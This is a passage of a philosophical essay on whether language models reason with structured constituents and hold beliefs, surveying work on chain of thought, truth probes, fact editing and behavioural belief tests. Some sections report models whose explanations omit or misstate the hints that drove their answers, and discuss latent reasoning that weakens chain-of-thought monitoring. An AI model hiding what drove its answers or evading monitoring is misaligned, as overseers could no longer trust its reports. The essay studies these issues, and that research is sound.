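A transformer writes one token at a time. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, describe the model as a function *F* that takes a text and returns the next token. If *w*₀ is the prompt and the dot means joining two strings, each round produces

*w*ᵢ₊₁ = *w*ᵢ · *F*(*w*ᵢ).

Suppose the prompt gives the letters ABCDE and asks for their order after three swaps: first with second, second with third, and third with fifth. The model writes "B", reads the prompt again with "B" at the end, writes "A", and continues until it has BACDE. It then needs only BACDE and the second swap to get the next arrangement, BCADE. The third swap gives BCEDA.

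Without writing out its reasoning, the model has to do all of this in one pass through its layers. Each layer can use only the results of the layers below it, so the number of layers limits how many steps can depend on one another. Each token the model writes becomes input to the first layer, so the model can use all its layers again for the next step. The text also works as extra memory, which the model can add to until its context window is full.

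Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, trained small transformers to combine sequences of rearrangements of five items. Models that could not write intermediate arrangements mostly stayed at about 20 percent accuracy, the same as guessing one of five numbers. Li and colleagues also trained models to predict the intermediate arrangements without reading their predictions back. These models received the same information in training as those that read their own steps, but only the latter solved the task well.

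The theoretical explanation depends on an unproved assumption. In a single pass, a transformer with a fixed number of layers and realistic numerical precision can compute no more than a class of shallow circuits called TC⁰. Most experts think these circuits cannot combine arbitrarily long sequences of rearrangements, but nobody has proved it. Transformers that write out a polynomial number of steps can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. According to Kolaitis and Sengupta, it is not even known whether TC⁰ circuits can solve all of those problems too.

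A transformer that can write unlimited text can simulate any Turing machine, including the tape machine that Fodor and Pylyshyn used to illustrate a classical system. The model cannot erase what it has written, so it records every move the machine makes. To find the symbol at the machine's current position on the tape, it adds up the past moves to get that position, finds the last time the machine was there, and reads what the machine wrote then. This construction proves that suitable weights exist, but training may not find them.

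### Agents whose memories are sentences

In *AI Wellbeing*, the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini apply the language-of-thought hypothesis to *language agents*, programs that combine a language model with text files recording the agent's observations, goals and plans. Their main example is Smallville, a simulated town that Joon Sung Park and others built in 2023. Each agent adds its observations to a "memory stream" in English. The language model rates the memories for importance, selects the relevant ones, draws general conclusions from them and writes a plan for the day. One agent, whose description included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party, invited every resident and asked what activities they would like.

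Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini use Fodor's three conditions from 1987 for a theory to be about beliefs and desires. The theory must postulate states that can be true or false (or satisfied or unsatisfied), have causal powers, and largely obey the generalisations of everyday psychology. Sentences in the memory stream have truth conditions and affect what the agent does, and one can predict the agent's behaviour by treating them as its beliefs and desires. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini conclude that language agents satisfy the language-of-thought hypothesis and that "their language of thought is English".

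The argument gives good reason to think that these agents meet the three conditions in Fodor's theory of belief, but those conditions mention neither constituents nor processes that respond to them. The agents' English sentences do have constituents. The program around the model mostly stores these sentences and passes them on whole, which it could do without tracking who invited whom. Whether anything responds to the sentences' structure therefore depends on the language model.

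The binding experiments are evidence that models use the structure of written sentences, at least in short texts, since they retrieved who lives where by a procedure that worked for any names. Stored sentences may also avoid the reversal curse, because a model can usually use a fact in its prompt in both directions. The evidence is weaker for problems that resemble familiar ones. Millière and Buckner cite a 2023 finding that models failed on variations of the question of whether a kilogram of metal is heavier than a kilogram of feathers. A model that had merely associated the question with its usual answer would say that they weigh the same even if the question compared one kilogram with two.

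Fodor would have had another objection, since he thought that learning English requires already having some other inner medium. The language model learned English through adjustments to its weights, and it interprets each stored sentence by turning it into vectors. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini can answer that the agent's planning still operates on English sentences. That seems right for its memory and plans, but the steps from one sentence to the next take place in the vectors. English is therefore at most one of the media in which the agent thinks.

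The agents also store desires differently than Fodor's theory describes. In his theory, a belief and a desire can share a representation and differ only in its role. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini identify an agent's desire with a stored sentence that begins "You desire that". Read literally, this is a belief about what the agent desires, and it works as a desire only because the model treats it as an instruction.

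### Training on the wrong steps

Researchers can test whether a model depends on the content of its text by training it on incorrect text. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained models to find paths through mazes on a 30 × 30 grid. The training traces came from A\*, a standard search algorithm, and listed each cell the algorithm considered, with the cell's distance from the start and estimated distance to the goal. A program could therefore check every step of the traces the models wrote.

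Models trained without traces solved 10 percent of new mazes of the same type, and models trained on correct traces solved 80 percent. Models trained on traces from other mazes solved 83 percent, although none of their traces was valid. On an unfamiliar type of maze, one model trained on mismatched traces solved 95 percent, compared with 62 percent for its counterpart trained on correct traces.

Reinforcement learning did not reliably make the traces valid either. In one model trained on correct traces, it raised the share of mazes solved from 56 to 89 percent, but the share of correct solutions with a valid trace fell from 81 to 43 percent. Valmeekam and colleagues suggest that traces help because they are consistent in form rather than because they are correct.

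A later experiment gives more support to the view that content matters. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) trained small models on artificial arithmetic word problems with up to 15 operations, then tested them on longer ones. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. A model that always answered zero would score about 15 percent.

| Traces used in training | Up to 15 operations | Exactly 15 | 20 operations |
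|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | 100 | 99 | 83 |
| First 10% of sentences scrambled | 100 | 99 | 84 |
| First 30% of sentences scrambled | 99 | 75 | 44 |
| Taken from other problems | 82 | 20 | 17 |
| None | 88 | 25 | 18 |

The 82 percent for mismatched traces is lower than the 88 percent for no traces at all. Most of the successes were on short problems, which the models could solve without useful written steps. Mismatched traces were useless on long problems, even though they had the same consistent form as valid ones, so consistency cannot be all that matters here. It remains unclear why such traces helped so much with mazes.

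The checker rejected all the scrambled traces, but at the 10 percent level about four-fifths of the text was intact, including the final steps. The scrambled part still contained its names and numbers, but in the wrong order. The models could have relied on the readable steps.

Even the model trained only on valid traces sometimes wrote invalid ones. Among its correct answers, the share with an invalid trace rose from 0.5 percent at 15 operations to 31.6 percent at 23. Just over half of the invalid traces at 23 operations passed every check on grammar and arithmetic and failed only on how the quantities were related. In one problem, for example, each marsh has 21 manatees, and each manatee has 21 salivary glands and 18 of another organ. The number of organs per manatee is the number of glands plus 18. A trace that added 18 to the number of manatees instead would use the wrong quantity but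 still reach the right total, because both numbers are 21.

These mistakes are evidence against a strict rule for choosing the inputs to each step. But the model still answered 58 percent of the 23-operation problems correctly, compared with 18 percent for the model without traces, so the written steps clearly helped. Puduppully and colleagues warn against extrapolating from models this small to the leading ones.

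### Explanations that omit the cause

A large model's trace can be sensible and still leave out what determined the answer. Chalmers grants that traces are attractive for interpreting AI systems, because they are already in propositional form and sometimes even include explicit goals or probabilities. But he objects that they are often unfaithful and probably very incomplete, citing a 2023 study by Miles Turpin and others in which models gave false accounts of why they had chosen an answer.

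More recent studies separate the trace from the visible answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) gave 12 open-weight reasoning models 498 questions with misleading hints, some of which appealed to a model's tendency to agree with the user. In 55 percent of the 10,506 cases where a model gave the wrong answer that the hint suggested, the trace and the final answer diverged over the hint. The rate ranged from 20 percent for Qwen3.5-27B to 95 percent for Step-3.5-Flash. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B acknowledged hints in 93 percent of its traces but in none of its answers, so its final explanations were much less faithful than its traces. The exact rates are uncertain, because two automatic methods of judging faithfulness gave overall scores of 70 and 83 percent.

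A trace that omits a hint the model used is a poor report of how the model reached its answer, but the written steps may still have been part of that reasoning. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) distinguishes two routes from the prompt to the answer, one through the trace and a shortcut that bypasses it. A model can use both at once, much as Claude 3.5 Haiku reached "Austin" both directly and by way of Texas.

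A test of Fodor and Pylyshyn's second condition would change the structure of a written step but keep its words. If a model has written "John is taller than Mary" and "Mary is taller than Sue", a researcher could change the first sentence to "Mary is taller than John". The model should then stop concluding that John is taller than Sue, and likewise with other names and other relations of this kind. A model that responds only to which words occur together would respond the same way to both versions.

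### Reasoning in vectors

Some models take intermediate steps without writing them. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) describes two, Coconut and CODI. An ordinary model turns its final activation vector into a word, which becomes its next input. Coconut and CODI feed the vector back instead, sometimes after a learned transformation, and return to words after a set number of steps. Coconut's training gradually replaces written steps with vectors, while CODI's compresses written explanations into them. *Retrofitting Recurrent Depth into a Pretrained Language Model* (2026) contrasts Coconut's method with *recurrent depth*, in which a model passes its activations through the same layers several times before producing a word. Running 50 layers four times allows as many successive steps as 200 layers would.

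According to *The Latent Space* (2026), Coconut's vectors can also represent several lines of reasoning at once, so the model can explore them in parallel. At a fork in a maze, a written trace has to describe the left and right paths one after the other. But adding paths together brings back the problem of binding, because the model needs to keep track of which step belongs to which path. Models that reason in vectors lose the literal constituents that text provides, and whether they have any other constituents depends on how their vectors are organised.

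*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) measures how much successive computation a network can do without interpretable intermediate steps such as written text. Longer computations have to go through such steps. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) uses a related measure and finds that this limit has grown slowly in open-weight models, mostly in line with the number of layers.

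Written English may become a smaller part of how the leading models reason. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) describes a news report that OpenAI had built its Astra model with a new architecture that could make its reasoning harder to monitor. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) notes that the architecture is reportedly a looped transformer, which reuses its layers. It also collects evidence that models which are better at predicting text can do more without writing their reasoning down.

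### A computer-checked proof

The strongest evidence that networks can reason validly is the mathematics they produced in 2026. In October, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. The result also settles, in every dimension, the Kakeya conjecture about how little room is needed to turn a needle. Human mathematicians had proved the three-dimensional case only in 2025. OpenAI reports in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (October 2026) that the models found the proof on October 18. A version in Lean, a language for computer-checkable proofs, was ready the next day, and OpenAI published both on October 26.

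In Lean, a proof is an expression built from smaller proofs. If *h* is a proof of "if P then Q" and *p* is a proof of P, then the expression "*h p*" is a proof of Q. Lean checks that *p* proves the "if" part of *h*'s statement, in the same way for any P and Q. A long proof consists of many such steps, and a small program called the kernel checks them all. Lean therefore meets both of Fodor and Pylyshyn's conditions for a classical system.

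When Lean accepts a proof, it certifies that the formal statement follows from its definitions and axioms, but people still have to confirm that the statement expresses the conjecture they had in mind. The models could not have found such a proof by luck, because 100 symbols can form 10²⁰⁰⁰ strings of 1,000 symbols, and almost none of them proves anything. The models also could not have retrieved a proof that nobody had written. They must have been sensitive, in some way, to what makes one mathematical step follow from another, so the view that networks can only repeat learned associations is no longer tenable.

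The proof is much weaker evidence about whether reasoning requires inner constituents, because the text itself supplied constituents. Lean checks only the finished proof, not the model's activations or failed attempts. OpenAI could have produced the same file with a model that wrote out every step in English or with one that did most of its reasoning in vectors.

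## Tests for belief in language models, 2021 to 2026

A model that has proved a theorem will probably say it believes the theorem if asked, but that answer is weak evidence of belief. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, point out that a model only has to give a reply that is reasonable in light of its training. It could do this without consulting any internal record of what is true.

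A model can also talk sensibly about belief by following a rule it has read. The philosopher G. E. Moore noticed in 1942 that "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is" could be true but is absurd to assert. Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, asked 12 models whether sentences like this make sense. Overall, the models rated them as making less sense than ordinary sentences but more than contradictions, as people do. The models that reasoned before answering accepted such sentences 53 percentage points more often when the speaker was only reading the first half aloud from a worksheet. But their judgements about which sentences a speaker could say in a given situation did not match their judgements about which situations a sentence could come from. Some of the models named Moore in more than 89 percent of their reasoning traces. Zheng and colleagues conclude that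 the models have learned the paradox as a fact about sentences rather than a requirement on speakers.

Researchers have therefore looked for beliefs in models' activations and in patterns across many of their decisions. None of their proposed tests mentions constituents, although one may be hard to pass without some kind of compositional structure.

### Probes for truth

In 2021, Belinda Li and others trained probes on a network that had processed sentences about a miniature world, such as "The key is in the chest". The probes could be used to predict from the network's activations whether a proposition about that world was true, but each proposition required separate training. A *truth probe* is meant to detect, for any statement, whether the model represents it as true or false.

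In 2023, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained truth probes on 6,084 statements about six subjects, such as "Tripoli is a city in Libya" (true) and "The hyena has a freshwater habitat" (false). They trained each probe on five subjects and tested it on the sixth, so a good score suggested that truths about different subjects had something in common inside the model. Levinstein and Herrmann repeated the experiment with Meta's LLaMA-30B, and the probes classified between 69 and 97 percent of the statements correctly. They then tested the probes on negated statements, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", which were rare in the original data.

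| Percentage correct | Last layer | Fourth from last | Eighth from last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | 83 | 82 | 81 |
| Negated facts | 41 | 37 | 37 |
| Negated facts, after extra training | 53 | 57 | 60 |
| Companies | 72 | 77 | 74 |
| Negated companies | 56 | 46 | 43 |
| Negated companies, after extra training | 57 | 63 | 60 |

About half of the negated statements were true, so five of the six probes without extra training did worse than guessing. A probe unaffected by "not" would classify each negation the same way as the original statement. If it classified 82 percent of the originals correctly, it would classify only 18 percent of the negations correctly. The actual scores were higher, so "not" affected the probes' output but did not reliably reverse it. Extra training that included the original versions of the test statements and negated statements about the other subject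 helped only a little.

Levinstein and Herrmann infer that the probes had found some other property that coincides with truth in the training data, such as being true and containing no negation. Adding negations to the data would rule out that property, but not others, such as being commonly believed or easy to check online. Researchers can only label statements that are clear and well established, and nearly all the true ones also have those properties.

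Even a perfectly accurate probe might not detect a model's beliefs. Levinstein and Herrmann imagine someone who predicts share prices by reversing the advice of an uncle who is always wrong. The uncle neither believes these predictions nor acts on them, although they depend entirely on his opinions.

Collin Burns and others had tried to avoid labels altogether. Their 2022 method, *contrast-consistent search*, uses pairs such as "The earth is flat" and "The earth is not flat". The probe gives the first statement a number *p*⁺ between 0 and 1 and the second a number *p*⁻. Training minimises the average of

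(1 − *p*⁺ − *p*⁻)² + min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)².

The first term is small when the two numbers add up to 1, as the probabilities of a statement and its negation should. The second stops the probe from giving 0.5 to everything. For example, the pair 0.6 and 0.4 has a loss of 0.16, and the pair 0.99 and 0.01 has a loss of 0.0001. Training therefore pushes the probe towards numbers near 0 and 1, however uncertain the model is.

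The probe's loss is as low when it gives 0.99 to "The earth is flat" and 0.01 to its negation as when it gives the reverse. A probe can therefore succeed by detecting the word "not", which Burns's team tried to prevent by rescaling the activations for each kind of statement. They reported accuracy above 80 percent on many datasets, but only 62 percent for GPT-J, the one model in their study with the same basic design as LLaMA. Levinstein and Herrmann got between 50 and 57 percent with LLaMA-30B, and 50 is the lowest possible score because the method does not fix which end of the scale means "true". Despite the rescaling, their probes had learned to detect negation. In the last layer, the average output was 0.97 for statements without "not" and 0.04 for statements with it.

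Disguising the "not" better would not solve a more general problem. The probability that a statement is both true and commonly believed, and the probability that it is false or not commonly believed, also add up to 1. The same is true if common belief is replaced with any other property, so consistency between a statement and its negation cannot single out truth.

Neither kind of probe tests for constituents. Each produces one number per statement, and a model with a separate, unstructured state for every statement could pass if its states for true statements had something in common. Contrast-consistent search also requires a relation between a statement and its negation, but two unstructured states could have that relation.

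### Truth under "not", "and" and "or"

*Truth is Universal* (2024) offers an explanation for the failure on negations. It reports that true and false statements separate within a two-dimensional part of activation space in models including Gemma-7B, LLaMA2-13B and LLaMA3-8B. One of its authors writes in a comment on *Iterative refinement stages of lying in LLMs* that the direction separating true from false is different for negated statements than for statements without negation, so a probe trained on one kind does not work on the other.

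A simplified example with two numbers shows how this could happen.

| Statement | First number | Second number |
|---|---|---|
| True, without "not" | 1 | 1 |
| False, without "not" | −1 | −1 |
| True, with "not" | 1 | −1 |
| False, with "not" | −1 | 1 |

If the training data contain no negations, a probe can classify every training example correctly using either number, so the data do not favor the first. But a probe that uses the first number will also classify every negation correctly, while one that uses the second will get every negation wrong. A probe that adds the two gets 0 for every negation, which gives it no basis for classifying them.

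In this example, the first number tracks whether the whole statement is true, and the second tracks whether it would be true without its "not". A model that worked like this would have separate records for a negation and for the statement inside it, as one would expect if it evaluated the inner statement first. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found a related pattern in 2023, in which probes worked best in later layers when the statements were more logically complex. This is some evidence that models build up the truth value of a complex statement in stages, but it does not show whether their representation of the statement's meaning has parts.

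Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, attribute probes' failures on negated statements to the models rather than the probes. They trained four kinds of probe on statements without negation and tested them on the negations, using eight Llama models and six subjects. The probes failed on all six subjects with the two versions of Llama-2-7B. They succeeded on four with Llama-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8B, on five with Llama-3.1-70B, and on all six with its instruction-tuned version. In the more capable models, the kind of probe made almost no difference. When the researchers replaced the weights of Llama-3.1-8B with random ones, the probes scored close to chance even on statements like those they were trained on, so the probes had not created the pattern themselves.

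However, Bao and colleagues set a low bar by counting any AUROC above 0.5, the value expected from guessing, as success. The AUROC is the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen true statement higher than a randomly chosen false one. They also did not test LLaMA-30B, so its failures could have come from the model, the choice of direction, or both.

They then tested statements joined by "and" or "or" in Llama-3.1-8B, using probes trained on the simple statements. All the probes succeeded by the same measure, though on three subjects they did clearly better with "and". This is weaker evidence of logical structure than it seems, because a probe could rank every true statement above every false one in each set while ignoring the connective. It would only have to add 1 for each true half and −1 for each false half. An "and" statement is true only if both halves are true, so true ones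 would score 2 and false ones 0 or −2. An "or" statement is false only if both halves are false, so false ones would score −2 and true ones 0 or 2. A stricter test would mix the two sets and use one cut-off for both. The probe would then have to accept "Paris is in France or Rome is in Spain" and reject the same sentence with "and".

### Four standards for a belief-like state

After these probes failed, *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposed four standards for an internal state that marks statements as true or false. A state can meet each standard to a degree, and the better it meets them, the more useful it is to call it a belief.

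| Standard | What it requires | Could states without parts meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The state is mostly right about things the model should know | Yes, with one state per statement |
| Coherence | Its verdicts are consistent, survive rewording and extend to logical combinations | Yes for a fixed list of statements, but doubtful for new ones |
| Uniformity | One method of decoding works for every subject | Yes, since a single direction for "true" has no parts |
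| Use | The model relies on the state, in the way appropriate to belief, when it produces its output | Yes, with the right causes and effects |

The first standard comes from the idea that true beliefs should help explain why a model does well. Requiring only reasonable beliefs would be fairer, as Herrmann and Levinstein admit, since someone could train a model only on falsehoods, but reasonableness is harder to test.

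Researchers test whether a model uses a belief by changing the internal state thought to encode it. Suppose a model advises someone to take an umbrella rather than a newspaper into the rain. Researchers find the state that marks "umbrellas help keep people dry" as true and push it towards "false". If the model now recommends the newspaper, it had been relying on that state. In general, this test is difficult because the effect of a belief depends on what else is happening in the model. For example, someone who wants to deceive needs true beliefs as much as someone who wants to inform, but uses them to say different things.

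Uniformity is a practical requirement. Herrmann and Levinstein think that a model that tracked truth in one way for cities and in another for numbers would have beliefs in some sense, but that researchers could not read its beliefs about a new subject. Herrmann and Levinstein also accept that, on many theories, belief does not need internal representations of truth. They look for these representations because researchers have nearly complete access to a model's internals and comparatively little behaviour to go on.

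Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, applied the four standards to several models. Large models did well on accuracy, and pushing their activations along the probes' directions reliably changed their behaviour. Training probes on varied data produced directions that worked across topics, but coherence was only moderate.

Coherence is also the standard that comes closest to requiring constituents. Herrmann and Levinstein want a method to work for two sentences joined by "and" if it works for each separately, as with "Paris is in France" and "Proust was a French author". They also want "the cup is to the right of the dog" to get the same verdict as "the dog is to the left of the cup". A stored list of verdicts would be enough for familiar sentences, but a model that handles combinations involving a newly learned fact must be calculating its verdicts from something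 about the parts, as with modus ponens.

A model with a stored map of a room could check two sentences about a cup against the same map, and could judge an "and" sentence by checking each half in turn. It would have to respond to the words in each sentence and to how they combine, but the information it stores need not take the form of inner sentences. Coherence over new combinations is therefore evidence that the model processes sentences compositionally, but only indirect evidence about the format of the beliefs that the sentences express.

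Some researchers use "belief" for something less than a proposition. Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026), in *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, gave models prompts such as "The capital of France is New York. What is the capital of France?" and measured how strongly the concepts of Paris and New York were present while the model reasoned. They copied activations into a separate run of the model, in place of the "x" in "Sure, I'll tell you about x", and checked whether the resulting text mentioned either city. For Google's Gemma-3 27B, the balance typically favoured the right answer by 0.45 when the prompt made no false claim. It typically favoured the wrong answer by 0.22 when the prompt attributed the false claim to an anonymous Reddit post, and by 0.40 when it cited the Encyclopaedia Britannica. Strengthening one of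 the concepts steered the models to the corresponding answer in 67 to 85 percent of cases.

These concepts clearly guide the models' answers, but a representation of Paris is neither true nor false. The belief would be that Paris is the capital of France, and the experiment measures only the representation of Paris, while the rest of that proposition comes from the question. The experiment therefore provides evidence for a possible constituent of a belief but does not identify the belief.

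### A game board and an edited fact

Othello-GPT has internal states that represent more than single concepts. It was trained on lists of Othello moves such as "F5 D6 C3", with no description of the board or the rules. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, report that probes classified each of the 64 squares as black, white or empty with an error rate of 1.7 percent. Chalmers thinks these results and the experiments that altered the represented board suggest that the network has attitudes to propositions such as *there is a black tile on e4*.

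If so, these attitudes are more like a map than a list of sentences. Each square can vary independently, which allows 3⁶⁴, or about 3 × 10³⁰, arrangements of the board. That is too many for the network to have a separate state for each, so the representation has reusable parts. But the probes test only for the colour at each square, so they provide no evidence that the network can represent that e4 *or* d3 is black, or that every corner is empty.

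The later studies that Millière and Buckner discuss complicate this picture, because the network seemed to rely on many local rules. One rule might mark e4 as black after certain moves, and another might do so after different ones. That alone would not count against the network's having a belief about e4, because people also reach the same belief in different ways. But if the rules disagree, so that the network treats e4 as black when it considers one move and as white when it considers another, its representation of the board is less coherent and, on Herrmann and Levinstein's view, less belief-like. A dispositional theorist would similarly say that the network is in between believing and not believing. Neither verdict depends on whether the representation has sentence-like structure.

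Researchers have also tried to find and change single facts in models trained on ordinary text. Chalmers describes a 2022 experiment by Kevin Meng and others on GPT-J, which completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". It had three steps:

1. They disrupted the activations for "The Eiffel Tower", so that the model no longer answered "Paris".
2. They restored the original activations one place at a time, to see which places brought the answer back. Apart from the last layer, certain activations in a middle layer mattered most.
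3. They adjusted the weights of that layer until the model answered "Rome".

A model edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome gave related answers consistent with the edit, such as advising someone who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome. So the new "fact" could serve as a premise for other conclusions, as a belief should. But given "Rome has a tower called", the model did not continue with "the Eiffel Tower". Such edits also seem to affect words rather than concepts, since models handle "cheese" and "fromage" quite separately.

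Fact editing provides some evidence of the kind of separate belief that Ramsey, Stich and Garon could not find in their own network, because it changes some answers about the tower. But the edit fails in the other direction, which suggests that no single state produces everything the model says about the tower's location. The model may store the fact twice, once for each direction, as some networks with the reversal curse seem to do, and the edit may have changed only one copy. Or the model may spread the fact over many connections, so that the edit only overrode the usual answer. Editing both directions and checking whether unrelated facts also change could test these possibilities. Neither result would show whether each belief has constituents.

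### Attitudes without a language of thought

Chalmers proposes to interpret AI systems in terms of *generalised propositional attitudes*, which do not require sentence-like structure. They include the map-like states of a mouse that knows its surroundings or a bee that senses its environment. These states represent the world as being a certain way and can be right or wrong, even if their contents are spatial layouts or sets of possible worlds. He would also include the states of a thermostat that registers 60 degrees and aims for 70.

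The concept of generalised attitudes makes it easier to study AI systems without first deciding whether they have minds, but it also sets a much lower standard. If a thermostat qualifies, a language model could have generalised attitudes whether or not it has beliefs in the sense that people do.

Chalmers's long-term goal is *thought logging*, a system that would record an AI system's attitudes as they occur. An entry for a chess program might list its goal of winning and its judgement that a certain queen move will win, with a confidence of 0.8. The log could not be complete, because anyone who believes P arguably also believes "P or Q" for every Q. Chalmers therefore suggests listing only the active or most important attitudes. He allows that some attitudes may have contents that no English sentence expresses, and researchers would need new notation for these.

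Existing methods are far from this goal. Fact editing handles one proposition at a time, which researchers must think of in advance, and it does not distinguish beliefs from goals. Propositional probes make some progress by combining names and countries into propositions that nobody listed beforehand. Constituents may therefore help someone read a system's beliefs, even if the system could have had beliefs without them.

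### Sixteen answers from one number

Belief can also be tested from the outside. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, asked whether one hidden number could predict how a model would respond to many different questions about the same case. They used 500 cases in each of three domains:

- **Medicine:** whether a patient has chronic kidney disease.
- **A game:** whether a player in Werewolf, in which players have secret roles, is the werewolf.
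- **Social science:** which of two experimental conditions produced the higher average result.

For each case, they gave the model 16 prompts. One asked for a numerical probability and two for a choice among five levels of likelihood. The other 13 asked for decisions, such as whether to test the patient, and some of these posed the same problem in different words. For example, a bet might gain 2 points if the patient has the disease and lose 1 if not. If *z* is the probability of disease, the expected gain is 2*z* − (1 − *z*), which is positive when *z* is above one third. Another prompt told the model to act if the probability was above one third, and a third told it that missing a case was twice as bad as a false alarm.

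Smolin and Wilder treat *z* as the model's degree of belief. For each decision, they assume that

logit Pr(act) = α + β logit(*z*),

where logit(*z*) is the logarithm of *z*/(1 − *z*) and β is positive. The probability of acting therefore always rises with *z*. This restriction is important, because a single number with unlimited decimal places could encode any set of answers if the formula were flexible enough. They estimated α and β for each prompt from some of the cases. For new cases, they inferred *z* from the model's answers to some prompts and used it to predict the others.

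For the most capable models, the predictions ranked pairs of answers correctly 80 to 95 percent of the time (chance is 50 percent) and accounted for 60 to 90 percent of the variance. The predictions were much worse for weaker models. For the best models, they remained accurate when the formula came from other domains and other framings of the decision. Using two hidden numbers instead of one did not detectably improve the predictions. The models' own probability reports were also informative, and in the best models they had over 90 percent of the predictive power of all the other answers combined.

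Weaker models were more sensitive to wording. For instance, they often required a higher probability before acting when the decision was presented as a bet. Such a model's answers to each kind of question could still rise and fall with the same hidden number, even though the model may seem incoherent. Smolin and Wilder therefore suggest that even weaker models have degrees of belief but do not reliably convert them into the decisions the instructions call for.

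This is good evidence that attributing beliefs to capable models helps predict what they do, and the researchers obtained it without examining activations. It isn't evidence for or against constituents, because all 16 prompts about a patient concern the same proposition, and one unstructured state that varied with the likelihood of kidney disease could produce all the answers. It would be more revealing to ask about combinations of propositions, for example to check whether the model's confidence that two patients both have the disease fits its confidence about each.

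### Whose beliefs, and which ones

How much this result proves depends on what belief is. Smolin and Wilder quote Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman's strong version of the view that successful prediction is enough for belief, on which a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if the hypothesis that it is rational and has them predicts its actions well enough. By that standard, capable models have beliefs at least about patients, werewolves and experiments. Smolin and Wilder claim only that it is useful to describe the models as having beliefs, and they accept that a sceptic could grant all their results and still deny that the models believe anything.

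According to Goldstein and Levinstein, Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever infer that language models have beliefs and desires directly from the models' ability to answer questions and make suggestions. This argument has the advantage of not depending on any particular theory of representation. But a critic can reply that answering questions, in the sense that implies belief, requires already having beliefs, and that a system without them just produces text that people can use as answers.

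Goldstein and Levinstein start from existing theories instead. They divide the problem into whether models represent the world and whether they have stable dispositions to act. On the first, they consider five conditions:

- Internal states carry information about the world.
- Those states affect what the system does.
- The system reasons with them in ways familiar from everyday psychology.
- Their structure mirrors what they represent.
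- They result from a process of selection, such as evolution or training.

They argue that language models satisfy all five conditions. The fourth concerns structure, but it does not require sentence-like parts, since a map or a circle of colours can satisfy it. They find the evidence for dispositions to act suggestive, particularly the evidence from games, but inconclusive, so they leave open whether models have beliefs and desires in the full sense.

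Others doubt that behaviour can show whether a model has beliefs. Clever Hans, a horse famous in the early twentieth century, seemed to do arithmetic by tapping his hoof, but he was responding to unintended cues from the people around him. Grzankowski (2024), in *Real sparks of artificial intelligence and the importance of inner interpretability*, argues that tests designed for children do not carry over to language models. People have independent reasons to think that a child's brain works much like an adult's, but they have no such reasons for a model trained on much of the internet. He concludes that researchers have to examine how the model produces its answers. He is criticising a study of GPT-4's intelligence and understanding, but the same worry applies to belief.

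Behaviour still matters when researchers examine a model's internal states. According to *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior*, researchers identify an internal state as a belief by checking whether it performs the functions that define belief. They need an account of those functions first, and on most theories the functions include effects on the system's behaviour.

It is also unclear what the believer would be. Philosophers including Pierre Beckmann and Patrick Butlin, writing in 2026, have discussed whether the beliefs might belong to the model as a set of weights, to one instance of it working on a particular text, or to a persona that the model adopts. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about a case several times and asked for probabilities after each line of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers about a case depended on which line of reasoning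 came before. One instance's answers still helped to predict another instance's decisions, but usually not as well as that instance's own answers did. This suggests that instances share many beliefs through their weights and acquire others as they reason, so whether a network believes something could depend on the instance.

Even for a single instance, different sets of beliefs may fit all the evidence. *Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?* raises this objection against thought logging, drawing on W. V. O. Quine and Donald Davidson, who argued that behaviour and the assumption of rationality often fail to determine what someone believes. Suppose a model gives a 60 percent probability that a patient has kidney disease but refuses a bet on it that would win 2 points or lose 1. The model may believe what it reports and dislike gambling, or it may have overstated its confidence. Smolin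 and Wilder settle such cases by using the reported probability to fix the scale of *z*. This is a sensible convention, but an interpreter who used the bets instead would attribute different beliefs to the same model.

Reusable constituents would narrow the range of possible interpretations. If the same internal part occurred in a model's states about the Eiffel Tower, the Seine and the French parliament, an interpretation of that part as standing for Paris would have to make sense of all those states. More than one interpretation might still fit, however. Quine raised this problem by imagining a linguist translating an unknown human language, even though such a language has words that recur across sentences.
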